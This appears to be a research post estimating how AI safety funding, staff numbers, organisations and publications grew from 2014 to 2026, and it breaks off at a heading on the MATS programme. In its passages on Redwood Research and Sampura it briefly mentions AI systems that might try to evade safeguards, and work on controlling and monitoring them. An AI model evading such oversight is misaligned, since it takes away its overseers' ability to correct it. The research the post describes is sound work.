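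The Centre found that its spending rose by only 0.4 per cent in 2025 on a like-for-like basis, to $20.5 million. Staff numbers rose from 42 to 66 during the year, but many of the new employees drew only part of a year's salary, so their full cost will appear in 2026. Costs fell by 7 per cent in Tier 3 and rose by 3 per cent in Tier 4. In Tier 2 they rose by 24 per cent, about as fast as the number of users, or by 59 per cent with marketing and communications included. Higher spending had not guaranteed growth in earlier years. According to the Centre, spending rose from $6.9 million in 2021 to $25.1 million in 2023, and participation then fell.

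### Donors

Moore's survey of effective giving organisations covers people whom the Centre's programmes may never reach. It estimates about 69,000 donors in 2024 and 86,000 in 2025, an increase of about a quarter. The organisations report their own counts, some do not respond, and anyone who gives through two of them is counted twice, so Moore treats the totals as correct only to an order of magnitude.

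Overlap does not distort the growth rate if the share of duplicates stays constant. If a fifth of the entries were duplicates in both years, the true numbers would be about 55,000 and 69,000, which gives the same rate. The rate would be too high if donors had begun to spread gifts over more organisations, or if more organisations had reported in the second year. GiveWell's count of its own identified donors avoids both problems, and it rose by 14 per cent in 2025.

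## Funding for AI safety, from a few million dollars to about $1 billion a year

The whole AI safety field spent $1.75 million in 2014. In 2025 Coefficient Giving more than doubled its commitments to AI safety, and it expects to nearly triple them in 2026. Participation in effective altruism grew by about a quarter in 2025. No single data series covers the years between 2014 and 2025. The available series differ in what they count as AI safety, and in whether they record money when a funder promises it or when a recipient spends it.

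### The first totals, 2014 to 2019

*A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026), a dataset of 323 events in the field's history, records almost no grants before 2014. The few people working on AI safety then were mostly at the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI, which had small budgets.

*Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (Farquhar, 2017) gave the first yearly totals. Farquhar added up the budgets of organisations working explicitly to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines, and estimated the relevant share for those that also did other work. Spending was $1.75 million in 2014, nearly all of it at the two institutes, then $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016. By then more than 50 organisations had some programme in AI safety. Farquhar's rough forecast for 2017 was $9.09 million, which would mean growth of 73 per cent a year from 2014. The forecast left out rationality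 training. The article's pie chart for 2017 includes it and shows $10.5 million.

The first large grants came in 2015. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, held a conference in Puerto Rico that January, and Elon Musk gave it $10 million that year. The institute awarded research grants in 2015, but Farquhar tried to count the money in the years when grantees did the work, and assumed that they spent none of it in 2015, 37 per cent in 2016, 31 per cent in 2017 and the rest later.

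The totals for these years look very different when they count money committed rather than money spent. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) committed $1.19 million to technical safety in 2015, $6.56 million in 2016 and $43.2 million in 2017, according to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*. The 2016 figure matches Farquhar's total by coincidence. The 2017 figure includes a $30 million grant to OpenAI, made in March after Farquhar's forecast, and is nearly five times what Farquhar expected the whole field to spend that year. High cryptocurrency prices also brought MIRI several donations from smaller donors in 2017, according to *Timeline of AI safety*.

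80,000 Hours used Open Philanthropy's grant database to estimate that effective altruists spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019. That year, Open Philanthropy granted $55 million over five years to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute at Georgetown University. The grant is larger than the estimate, so 80,000 Hours cannot have counted it in full. Spending did grow, but the change of method must account for some of the rise from $9 million to $40 million in two years.

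### Two counts of 2024

*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (McAleese, 2025) counts $111.2 million in AI safety funding for 2024, based on the grants that funders publish. The total covers work to reduce risks from advanced AI, such as extinction, and excludes nearer concerns such as fairness, privacy and jobs. Open Philanthropy supplied $63.6 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund $13.2 million, the US National Science Foundation $10 million and a one-off OpenAI programme $9.9 million.

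AI safety funding had not been growing quickly, judging by published grants. Open Philanthropy's total peaked at $81.7 million in 2021 and was about $46 million in 2023. The FTX Future Fund briefly added an estimated $32 million in 2022.

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives much higher figures for its own grants. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It committed another $352 million in August 2026 alone, about as much as in all of 2025, and in September it was on track for more than $1 billion for the year.

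Coefficient Giving's own figure for 2024, $168 million, is 2.6 times McAleese's. It did not itemise that figure, so outsiders can't reconcile the two exactly, but much of the gap probably comes from field-building. For example, Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* (2024) records $2.4 million for MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. Open Philanthropy filed the grant under capacity building for global catastrophic risks, so anyone who selects grants by the label "AI" will miss it. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* counts only technical safety and gives a still lower total of about $28 million from Open Philanthropy in 2024.

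Grants published late or not at all, which also distorted the totals for effective altruism as a whole, probably explain most of the rest. McAleese collected the 2024 data in January 2025, so they would miss any grants published later. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide to the field's funders from the public grantmaking platform Manifund, found that three 2026 grants announced by Coefficient Giving, worth over $240 million together, were missing from Coefficient Giving's database. For 2025 the database listed $324.3 million for the whole AI fund, which also pays for governance and policy. That is less than the $351 million that Coefficient Giving reported for technical safety, security and field-building alone.

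McAleese's figure for the Survival and Flourishing Fund also looks low. It is based on $19.9 million of grants to all causes in 2024, while the fund's own chart shows $41 million.

Coefficient Giving's figure is therefore the better guide to its own giving, though nobody outside the organisation can check it. Its estimate for the whole field is harder to accept. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) put climate philanthropy at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, and at about 20 times philanthropy for AI safety and security in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety and security. Replacing the $63.6 million in McAleese's table with $168 million raises the table's total to only $216 million. Coefficient Giving's estimate may include policy work and private donors that no database covers, but it is very rough.

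| Year | $ million | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1.75 | Farquhar | Spending, whole field |
| 2015 | 3.28 | Farquhar | Spending, whole field |
| 2016 | 6.56 | Farquhar | Spending, whole field |
| 2017 | 9.09 (forecast) | Farquhar | Spending, whole field |
| 2019 | about 40 | 80,000 Hours | Spending by effective altruists |
| 2023 | about 80 | McAleese | Grants by three large funds |
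| 2024 | 111 | McAleese | Grants, whole field |
| 2024 | 168 | Coefficient Giving | Its own commitments |
| 2025 | 351 | Coefficient Giving | Its own commitments |
| 2026 | over 1,000 (expected) | Coefficient Giving | Its own commitments |

Funding rose by 109 per cent in 2025, to $351 million, on Coefficient Giving's own figures. It would appear to have tripled if the $351 million were compared with McAleese's $111 million. Reaching $1 billion in 2026 would be a further rise of 185 per cent. Growth from $1.75 million to $1 billion in twelve years is 70 per cent a year, but that compares spending by a whole field with promises by one funder.

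### Promised money and spent money

When grants last several years, commitments can run far ahead of spending. Coefficient Giving named three very large grants in its September post:

- Resolution, a new organisation for research on alignment (getting AI systems to behave as intended), received $160 million, Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant.
- Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they try to evade safeguards, is to receive more than $70 million over two years.
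- Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, is to receive $68 million over three years, more than double its support over the previous four.

Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base amount of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs.

The three grants total about $298 million. Redwood would spend $35 million a year and Epoch about $23 million. If Resolution spent its base amount over three years, the three organisations would together spend about $94 million a year, less than a third of the sum committed.

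The same calculation works for a funder's whole budget. Suppose every grant lasts *n* years and recipients spend it evenly, starting in the year of the grant. If *C* is the amount committed in a year, then:

spending in year *t* = (*C*<sub>*t*</sub> + *C*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + … + *C*<sub>*t*−*n*+1</sub>) / *n*

Based on Coefficient Giving's figures and $1 billion of commitments in 2026, spending that year would be about $675 million if grants lasted two years and about $505 million if they lasted three. Both estimates are probably too high, because more than a third of the year's expected commitments came in August, when recipients had little of the year left to spend them. If commitments then stayed at $1 billion a year, spending would keep rising until 2027 or 2028.

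The lag between grants and spending also makes declines in spending more gradual. Open Philanthropy's grants peaked in 2021, but that year's total included $11 million for a Berkeley research centre over five years, so the later fall in grants does not necessarily mean that researchers had less to spend.

### Larger and faster grants

Coefficient Giving has reached these sums mainly by making bigger grants. Its AI fund listed 189 grants in 2025, averaging $1.7 million. Manifund found 75 listed for 2026 by the start of November, averaging $3.2 million, or $6.2 million with the three missing grants included. Most of Coefficient Giving's catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million date from 2026. The funder has also encouraged its strongest grantees to ask for more, including money for computing power and for salaries high enough to attract top talent.

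Grants are now approved faster. Investigations are shorter, and a typical grant needs approval from one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after first speaking with him. Tsimerman, a mathematician and Fields medallist, is setting up an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety.

Its staff also help start organisations that they think should exist, by identifying a gap and looking for a founder. In September 2026 they launched Project Tailwind, a call for founders that offers from $200,000 for a first attempt to more than $200 million for a large organisation. Such founders can come from government or from other research groups. According to Resolution, its chief founder, Geoffrey Irving, was chief scientist at the UK government's AI Security Institute, and others came from the research group Timaeus.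 Timaeus started in 2023 with $143,000 from four people using Manifund's platform, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026).

Coefficient Giving is increasing its funding quickly mainly because it thinks AI capable of transforming society may arrive within a few years. The leader of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking cites rapid progress in capabilities, AI agents that write software, and the revenue growth of AI companies. Coefficient Giving also expects many new donors. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so funding them now should help them use those later donations well. Some of the increase makes up for earlier delay. In 2025 Coefficient Giving admitted that it had been slow to act on its view that better AI models were making technical safety research more valuable.

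Coefficient Giving says staff time is now what limits its grantmaking. In *AI Safety Is Extremely Bottlenecked on Grantmakers*, Muehlhauser (2026) expected a new grantmaker there to move more than $30 million in the first year, and wrote that without enough grantmakers the money would usually sit in an account for another year. The claim is plausible, since Manifund counts 43 grant staff on Coefficient Giving's AI teams, and $1 billion divided among them is about $23 million each.

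One commenter found the shortage hard to believe, and could name five organisations, including METR and Apollo, that could each use another $10 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives to such groups after a month or two of work by temporary evaluators, and the commenter asked why Coefficient Giving could not do the same. Muehlhauser replied that some groups want money from other donors, some would use it in ways that fall below Coefficient Giving's standard, and some are waiting for staff to review them. Founding new organisations also takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications. This answers much of the objection, but Coefficient Giving chose to put staff on the slower work, and closed one of its calls for proposals to free them for it.

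Another commenter cited the 2017 grant to OpenAI, which "looks fairly terrible with the benefit of hindsight", as a reason to be careful. Coefficient Giving says it will keep turning down good proposals and put results ahead of the amount it gives. It is too early to tell whether shorter investigations have made its grants worse.

In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Mowshowitz (2025) recalled struggling to find worthy applications as an evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2021. By 2025, there were more good applications than the fund could support.

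### The other funders

Manifund's table covers 13 funders. The version below combines the four smallest. For Coefficient Giving in 2025, it uses the funder's own figure instead of Manifund's $409 million, which comes from the public database. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 351 | 1,000 | Its own forecast |
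| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | A target it has since taken down |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | The most it plans to give, all causes |
| Astralis Foundation | unknown | 100 | A fundraising target |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Results of its main round |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Its forecast for a first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | Private communication |
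| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Manifund's estimate |
| Four smaller funders | 7 | 33 | Mixed |
| **Total** | **about 510** | **about 1,850** | |

The total for 2026 is the sum of funders' plans, some of them doubtful, and it counts some money twice when one funder gives through another. Coefficient Giving's share would fall from 69 to 54 per cent only if the other funders met their targets.

The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI, is the biggest new funder and the one whose spending on AI safety is least certain. In June 2026 it was finalising more than $130 million of grants for "AI resilience", which includes biological and cyber defence as well as the safety of AI models. It had not published a list of these grants by November. The Next Web (2026) reports that the foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026 across all its programmes, including medical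 research.

Longview Philanthropy mostly advises wealthy donors and recommends grants to them. It directed over $60 million to AI safety in 2025, more than twice as much as in 2024. An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* forecast about $350 million for 2026, by doubling the half-year rise in Longview's published running total from $89 million to $266 million. The November edition uses a forecast of $200 million.

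Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, funds work on AI misuse, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between them, but its $100 million also covers animal welfare and other causes. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, gave about $10 million to 27 academic projects in 2025. It issued three calls for AI safety proposals in 2026 and had announced no winners by November.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, on the advice of part-time evaluators. *SFF 2025 Funding by Cause Area* (2025) classified the fund's recipients using their websites and estimated that $29 million of its $34 million in grants went to AI. In 2026 the fund recommended $63 million in grants in its main round, compared with a forecast of $14 million to $28 million. Nearly all of the growth came from a new participant, Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune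 also funds Coefficient Giving. He is paying for $29 million of the grants, and Tallinn is paying for the other $34.1 million, about the same as the year before.

According to the earlier edition of the bulletin, the large funders other than the OpenAI Foundation had been giving to AI safety for years, and public interest in AI had not yet brought in much money from new donors. Some new funders have appeared since. In September 2026 the German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years. Astralis pools money from more than a dozen donors and takes none from large AI companies or their employees.

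Smaller funders can have an effect out of proportion to their share of the money. Coefficient Giving says many grantees want less than half of their funding to come from any one source, so a dollar from another donor can allow Coefficient Giving to give one more. Policy groups also benefit from donors who suit their politics or their country. When advising outside donors, Coefficient Giving can usually find grants it considers two to five times as cost-effective as the weakest AI safety grants funded by Good Ventures.

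Funding is more likely to be counted twice when an organisation has several donors. For example, the research group FAR.AI obtained over $30 million of commitments in 2025 from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

### Government and company money

Governments became substantial funders in 2023, when Britain announced £100 million for the taskforce that grew into its AI Security Institute. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* lists these public sums, converted to dollars and added up over all years to mid-2026:

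| Public body or programme | $ million |
|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | 159 |
| ARIA (UK research agency), Safeguarded AI | 74 |
| Canada's AI safety institute | 36.5 |
| US National Science Foundation | 20 |
| Australia's AI safety institute | 19.7 |
| US AI safety institute | 10 |
| DARPA (US defence research agency) | 10 |
| EU AI Office | 9.8 |
| **Total** | **about 339** |

*A Genealogy of AI Safety* concludes from such figures that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. That holds only for the grants in its dataset, which omits much of Coefficient Giving's funding. Coefficient Giving's commitments for 2025 alone exceeded the total in this table. The government figures also mix budgets with grants and include some private money. Open Philanthropy paid $5 million of the National Science Foundation's $20 million. The British total includes the Alignment Project, a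 research fund of over £27 million to which AI companies and charities contribute. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced $7.5 million for it.

Other company support for outside researchers has been modest or hard to value. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, set up a fund of just over $10 million in 2023 and now seems to be winding it down. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia committed computing power that it valued at $250 million to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Spread over five years, that is $50 million a year. Venture capitalists have put about $268 million into AI safety and security start-ups, but they expect a return, so the dataset lists those investments separately from grants.

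The largest gap in all these totals is probably the work that AI companies do themselves. Farquhar put it at $1.6 million in 2016, assuming that each researcher cost $300,000. McAleese used a similar method for Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and a smaller company, Conjecture:

yearly contribution = number of safety staff × median salary × 2

The factor of two covers benefits, offices, computing and other costs, and comes from the accounts of non-profits. The result was $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million.

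That figure is now badly out of date, since it was based on Anthropic having 164 employees and 10 to 40 people working on safety. It was probably too low even then, because AI companies use far more computing power per researcher than non-profits do. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power over four years to one safety team, which it disbanded the following May.

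## Counting AI safety staff and organisations

Stephen McAleese, who compiled the 2024 funding total of $111 million, also counted about 400 full-time equivalents (FTEs) working on AI safety in 2022 and about 1,100 in September 2025. Two people working half-time make one FTE. These counts imply growth of 40 per cent a year, but McAleese's own trend lines give 21 per cent for technical staff and about 30 per cent for non-technical staff. The rates differ because McAleese had to guess staff numbers for earlier years, and because the second count used a broader list of organisations. Allowing for both, growth was probably between 26 and 39 per cent a year.

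### How McAleese made the counts

*Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (McAleese, 2022) lists the organisations working to reduce existential risk from AI and estimates how many people did that work at each. The best evidence was a web page naming an organisation's researchers. Where there was none, McAleese asked people at the organisation, counted the people who wrote its safety publications, or used LinkedIn. McAleese also looked at who had posted over about six months on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion, and found roughly 80 people who belonged to none of the listed organisations, including independent researchers, doctoral students and people in training programmes.

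The totals were 277 technical and 86 non-technical researchers, which McAleese rounded up to 300 and 100. Each row had a 95 per cent interval; the low ends add up to 140 people and the high ends to 761. After readers' corrections, McAleese deleted two non-technical groups that had no full-time researchers. Another reader had heard that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology had well under 10 people focused on safety, but McAleese kept the estimate of 10. The figure in the 2025 list is 20.

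In December 2022, 80,000 Hours also estimated that there were about 400 people, with a 90 per cent interval of 200 to 1,000. This estimate is only partly independent support, because it averaged three methods, one of which adapted McAleese's figures.

For *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese (2025) searched for organisations with Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, and got further data from Ryan Kidd of the training programme MATS. After looking at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn profiles and publications, McAleese made an "intuitive guess" at the number of staff. This time the estimates for individual organisations had no intervals.

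| | 2022 | 2025 | Annual growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical FTEs | 300 | 600 | 26% |
| Non-technical FTEs | 100 | 500 | 71% |
| **Total** | **400** | **1,100** | **40%** |

With the unrounded figures, 363 and 1,104, growth is 45 per cent a year. In a comment in the thread *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, McAleese estimated about 580 people by assuming that the 400 had grown by 28 per cent a year for a year and a half, so this figure is not a third count.

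### Why the fitted rates are lower

McAleese wanted a trend from 2010 onwards but had only current staff numbers, so the 2025 dataset uses each organisation's current number for every year since it started. It lists Anthropic with 40 technical safety staff from its first year, 2021, although McAleese had counted 15 there in 2022. It lists Google DeepMind with 30 from 2010, when the company was a new start-up.

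Assuming that each organisation always had its 2025 headcount inflates the totals for early years and so lowers the growth rate. A reader who had been around in 2015 recalled at most 30 people doing this research, against about 50 in the dataset, and McAleese agreed that 50 was too high. The assumption also means that hiring at existing organisations doesn't affect the trend, so the fitted 21 per cent is the rate at which new organisations appeared, weighted by their size in 2025.

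In 2022 McAleese assumed that each organisation grew in a straight line from zero to its size that year, which gave a growth rate of 28 per cent a year for technical staff. The drop from 28 to 21 per cent is therefore not evidence that the field's growth slowed. The table below applies both assumptions to the 2025 lists and compares the results with McAleese's 2022 counts. The lists have 604 active technical FTEs and 489 non-technical ones.

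| Basis of the 2022 figure | Technical, 2022 | Growth to 2025 | Non-technical, 2022 | Growth to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present staff in every year | 386 | 16% | 294 | 18% |
| Straight-line growth since founding | 190 | 47% | 170 | 42% |
| McAleese's count at the time | 277 | 30% | 86 | 78% |

The actual count of technical staff falls between the figures the two assumptions give. For Anthropic, the straight-line assumption gives 16 people in 2022, close to the 15 counted. The count of non-technical staff is far below both figures, so assumptions about hiring cannot explain the whole gap, and McAleese must also have counted different organisations.

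The estimated growth rate also depends on the shape of the fitted curve. An exponential curve fitted the technical data best, with growth of 24 per cent a year in organisations and 21 per cent in staff. A straight line fitted the non-technical data well, although growth sped up around 2023. A straight line adds the same number of people each year, so it has no constant percentage rate. McAleese's "approximately 30%" matches the constant annual rate that would take the non-technical series from its first value, 10 FTEs in 2010, to its last. All 10 are listed at DeepMind, which is unlikely to have had ten policy staff in the year it opened. A straight line between the same two values adds about 32 people a year, which amounts to growth of only 7 per cent a year by 2025.

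### How much of the growth came from a longer list

Comparing the two lists name by name separates organisations that grew from organisations that McAleese had left out the first time.

| Organisations | Technical FTEs, 2025 | Non-technical FTEs, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| On the 2022 list | 223 | 166 |
| Already existed in 2022, but not on that list | 143 | 128 |
| Started in 2023 or later | 238 | 195 |
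| **Total** | **604** | **489** |

The figure of 71 per cent annual growth is too high because the 2022 list omitted thirteen non-technical organisations that already existed, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute and The Future Society. The non-technical organisations on the list had 76 staff in 2022 and have since grown by about 30 per cent a year. If the thirteen missing organisations already had their present 128 staff, the 2022 total should have been about 204, and growth since then was 34 per cent a year. If they had half as many, the total should have been 140, and growth was 52 per cent a year.

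The technical growth rate needs less correction, because the 80 unaffiliated researchers in the 2022 count partly made up for the groups that McAleese had not listed. Replacing those 80 people with the missing groups gives growth of 21 per cent a year if the groups were already at their present size in 2022, or 31 per cent if they were half that size, compared with the headline 26 per cent. For technical and non-technical staff together, the same calculation gives 26 or 39 per cent.

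Technical organisations on the 2022 list grew only slightly, from 197 to 223 people. This is partly because three of them had closed and partly because some of McAleese's figures were guesses. For example, the estimate for the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley fell from 25 to 10, but someone who works there put the true figure at about 18.

The 2025 list also includes organisations that mainly support researchers. MATS, the Constellation research centre and the London Initiative for Safe AI have 48 technical FTEs between them. In 2022 McAleese counted participants in programmes like MATS among unaffiliated researchers.

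### Who is missing, and who should not be there

The same reader from Berkeley objected that McAleese had counted people at AI safety organisations, not people working on AI safety. Many academics do safety work without calling it that or belonging to a listed group. McAleese accepted this, and gave the example of a researcher who divides their time between new alignment methods and ordinary tests of language models, and whom the count omits entirely. McAleese suggested adding an "other" category, which the 2022 count had and the 2025 count lacks.

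80,000 Hours, in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, also thinks 1,100 might be an undercount. It estimates that a few thousand people focus on the most important risks from advanced AI, but gives no breakdown. Comparing this figure with its estimate of 400 for 2022 would exaggerate growth, because the 2022 figure left out about 800 people in supporting roles.

The estimates for AI companies are also weak. McAleese estimated their safety staff from research agendas and publications, and tried to include only teams working full time on safety. One reader was surprised that the estimates for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were so low, and another thought DeepMind's team had more than 40 people, not 30. The five largest technical employers on the list have 181 of the 604 FTEs, so errors in a few rows could shift the total noticeably. The non-technical list included OpenAI and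 DeepMind but not Anthropic. McAleese promised to add more companies, and the summary now gives 500 FTEs at 49 organisations, though the published table still shows 489 at 45.

Readers also named missing non-technical groups, such as Pour Demain and the Centre for Future Generations, and said that many Chinese groups were absent. The technical list has one research group in China, at Peking University, with 10 people. *AI safety*, a data page from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University, suggests that this count is far too low. Chinese organisations contributed to 12 per cent of English-language articles on AI safety between 2019 and 2024, second only to American ones. Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences were among the three most productive institutions in the world, and neither is on McAleese's list. ETO defines safety much more broadly than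 McAleese does, so not everyone who wrote those articles would qualify for the list.

Other errors make the total too high. The list gives the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge 25 FTEs, but a researcher there guessed that perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the governance of transformative AI. The same researcher expected a similar problem with the Ada Lovelace Institute. McAleese had tried to estimate the relevant fraction of each organisation but conceded that some fractions were too high. The first version of the technical list also included Apart Research twice, with 10 and 40 people. McAleese now lists it once, with 30, but the summary still gives a total of 70 technical organisations, while the table has 69.

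Closures are easy to miss in a list made by searching for organisations that exist today. Only three technical organisations have a closing date, and the non-technical table has no column for one. Encultured AI, which had two researchers in 2022, is missing from the 2025 list without explanation. Leaving out closed organisations understates the early totals and overstates growth, while giving every organisation its present staff does the opposite. A closing date also does not always mean that an organisation shut down. MIRI is listed as closing as a technical organisation in 2024, but appears the same year as an advocacy group with five staff.

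Another reader noticed that McAleese's estimates for past years kept rising. The 2022 model gave fewer than 50 technical researchers for 2016, and the 2025 model gave more than 100. The reader argued that if McAleese always discovers groups years late, the present count may be too low by 50 to 100 per cent. But most of the increase came from the change in growth assumptions. With straight-line growth, the 2025 list gives only about 40 researchers for 2016. The field may well be larger than the count, but this revision is poor evidence for that.

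The data for 2025, the last year covered, are also incomplete. The list has 15 technical organisations that started in 2024 and only five from 2025. When one reader suggested that the curve was levelling off, McAleese replied that the count ended in September. New organisations also take time to get noticed, so the true number for 2025 is probably higher still.

### What publications show

Counting papers avoids the need for a list of organisations but still requires a definition of AI safety. ETO's *How we define AI safety* explains that the field has no authoritative journal, no single category in the main research repositories and no accepted standard for what belongs. ETO therefore trained a machine learning model to recognise articles that fit its own, very broad definition. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023. The yearly number grew by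 312 per cent over those years, or 33 per cent a year, but safety still made up only about 2 per cent of AI research. DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024) gives figures from an earlier release, in which the yearly number grew by 315 per cent between 2017 and 2022, from around 1,800 articles to over 7,000.

A narrower measure shows much faster growth. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. An AI model read each title and abstract and classified 2,328 of the papers as AI safety.

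| Conference year | AI safety papers | All papers | AI safety as a share of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The number of safety papers grew by 149 per cent a year between 2022 and 2025, several times as fast as McAleese's staff numbers. Accepted papers of all kinds grew by 35 per cent a year, so part of the increase reflects larger conferences. Most of the rest came from people outside the organisations that McAleese counts. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known AI safety organisation, programme or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose full text was available had such a link, or 16 per cent. The method misses an estimated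 tenth of these links, but counting them would still leave most of the 2026 papers without one.

This is the best evidence that McAleese's count leaves out many researchers, and that the number it leaves out has grown faster than the number it includes. But some of these researchers may have little interest in catastrophic risks. The largest topics were interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), with 657 papers, and alignment training, with 457. Both help make products better as well as safer. AI control, the speciality of Redwood Research, had only nine papers in eight years. Dedicated safety organisations publish much of their work as preprints, reports and blog posts, so the conference data understates their output.

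Two other measures also rose quickly. The number of researchers who list "AI governance" as an interest on Google Scholar went from 45 in 2022 to over 300 in 2025, growth of 88 per cent a year. Anyone can add the label without changing what they work on, so the count partly measures how fashionable the term has become. A comment on McAleese's 2022 post cites a paper that found fewer than 20 new Alignment Forum posts and preprints on alignment in 2017 and more than 400 in 2022. Forum posts grew much faster than preprints, and McAleese dates the Forum itself to 2018, so its opening explains some of the increase.

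None of these measures shows slower growth than McAleese's corrected headcount. ETO's broad count grew at a similar rate, 33 per cent a year, but over an earlier period.

### How the mix of organisations changed

McAleese's lists contain 69 technical and 45 non-technical entries. Six organisations appear on both, so the lists cover 108 organisations in total. The staff figures below are for 2025, except for the three organisations that had closed.

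| First year | Technical organisations | Technical FTEs | Non-technical organisations | Non-technical FTEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2015 | 5 | 56 | 6 | 49 |
| 2016–2019 | 8 | 78 | 11 | 163 |
| 2020–2022 | 26 | 252 | 8 | 82 |
| 2023–2025 | 30 | 243 | 20 | 195 |
| **Total** | **69** | **629** | **45** | **489** |

Technical work expanded first. Fifty-six of the 69 technical organisations date from 2020 or later, and nearly half of those started before 2023, when ChatGPT brought AI risk into wide public debate. Non-technical organisations started in two waves, 11 between 2016 and 2019 and 20 from 2023 onwards. The dates are approximate, since McAleese sometimes gives the year an organisation began rather than the year it took up AI safety.

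The earliest technical groups were independent or university institutes that worked largely on theory. From 2016 the new entries were mostly university research groups, along with OpenAI. The years from 2020 to 2022 added Anthropic, Redwood Research and several other non-profits, as well as the first organisations devoted to training or housing researchers. (The training programmes have had a large effect on who enters the field.)

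The largest new speciality since 2023 is evaluations, which means testing models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. Its 100 FTEs work at three organisations founded in 2023: the UK's AI Security Institute, METR and Apollo Research. Interpretability has 122 FTEs, and seven of its ten organisations started in 2023 or later. Work on the safety of large language models comes fourth in the corrected table, with 87 FTEs, although McAleese ranks it among the top three categories by staff. Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of idealised agents that was MIRI's speciality, has eight active FTEs left.

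Thirty-nine of the 69 technical organisations have five people or fewer, and many of these are one professor's research group or a start-up. The number of organisations is therefore a poor measure of the number of people. One new government institute with 50 staff adds as much research capacity as ten typical new groups.

Governments also account for much of the recent growth in non-technical work. The European AI Office has 50 non-technical FTEs on the list, the UK institute has 25 (besides its 50 technical staff), and the American institute has 10. Together they make up 85 of the 195 non-technical FTEs at organisations that started in 2023 or later. Six of the nine advocacy groups on the list also started in those years, including PauseAI and ControlAI, but all nine have only 79 FTEs between them.

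No comparable recount for 2026 seems to exist, and the 2025 figures are probably already well out of date. Funding has risen sharply since then, and new organisations have appeared, including Resolution, with its $160 million grant. A smaller one is Sampura Research, a non-profit started by former Google researchers. According to NDTV Profit's *Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid To Prevent Rogue Models*, it has raised $6.5 million, with another $4.2 million pledged, to build a system in which people and AI jointly check the behaviour of AI models. Its co-founder Joshua Jacob had not yet joined when the article appeared, so including Sampura would add an organisation to the count but very few staff.

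## Training programmes that bring people into AI safety

People usually enter AI safety by taking an introductory course, learning practical skills on a harder one, doing a few months of mentored research on a fellowship, and then applying for jobs. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* gives estimates from two training organisations, Kairos and Constellation, that around 2,000 people will complete research fellowships in 2026 and another 300 will complete other kinds. That is twice as many people as McAleese counted in the whole field in September 2025.

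BlueDot Impact runs the best-known introductory courses. ARENA teaches technical skills in a machine learning boot camp, and SPAR, which Kairos runs, pairs beginners with mentors for remote research projects. MATS is the largest of the well-known full-time fellowships. Few people go through all four types of programme. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026) describes how Adam Kaufman joined a reading group at Harvard, met the head of Redwood Research at a retreat, did MATS at Redwood and stayed on as an employee.

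### MATS

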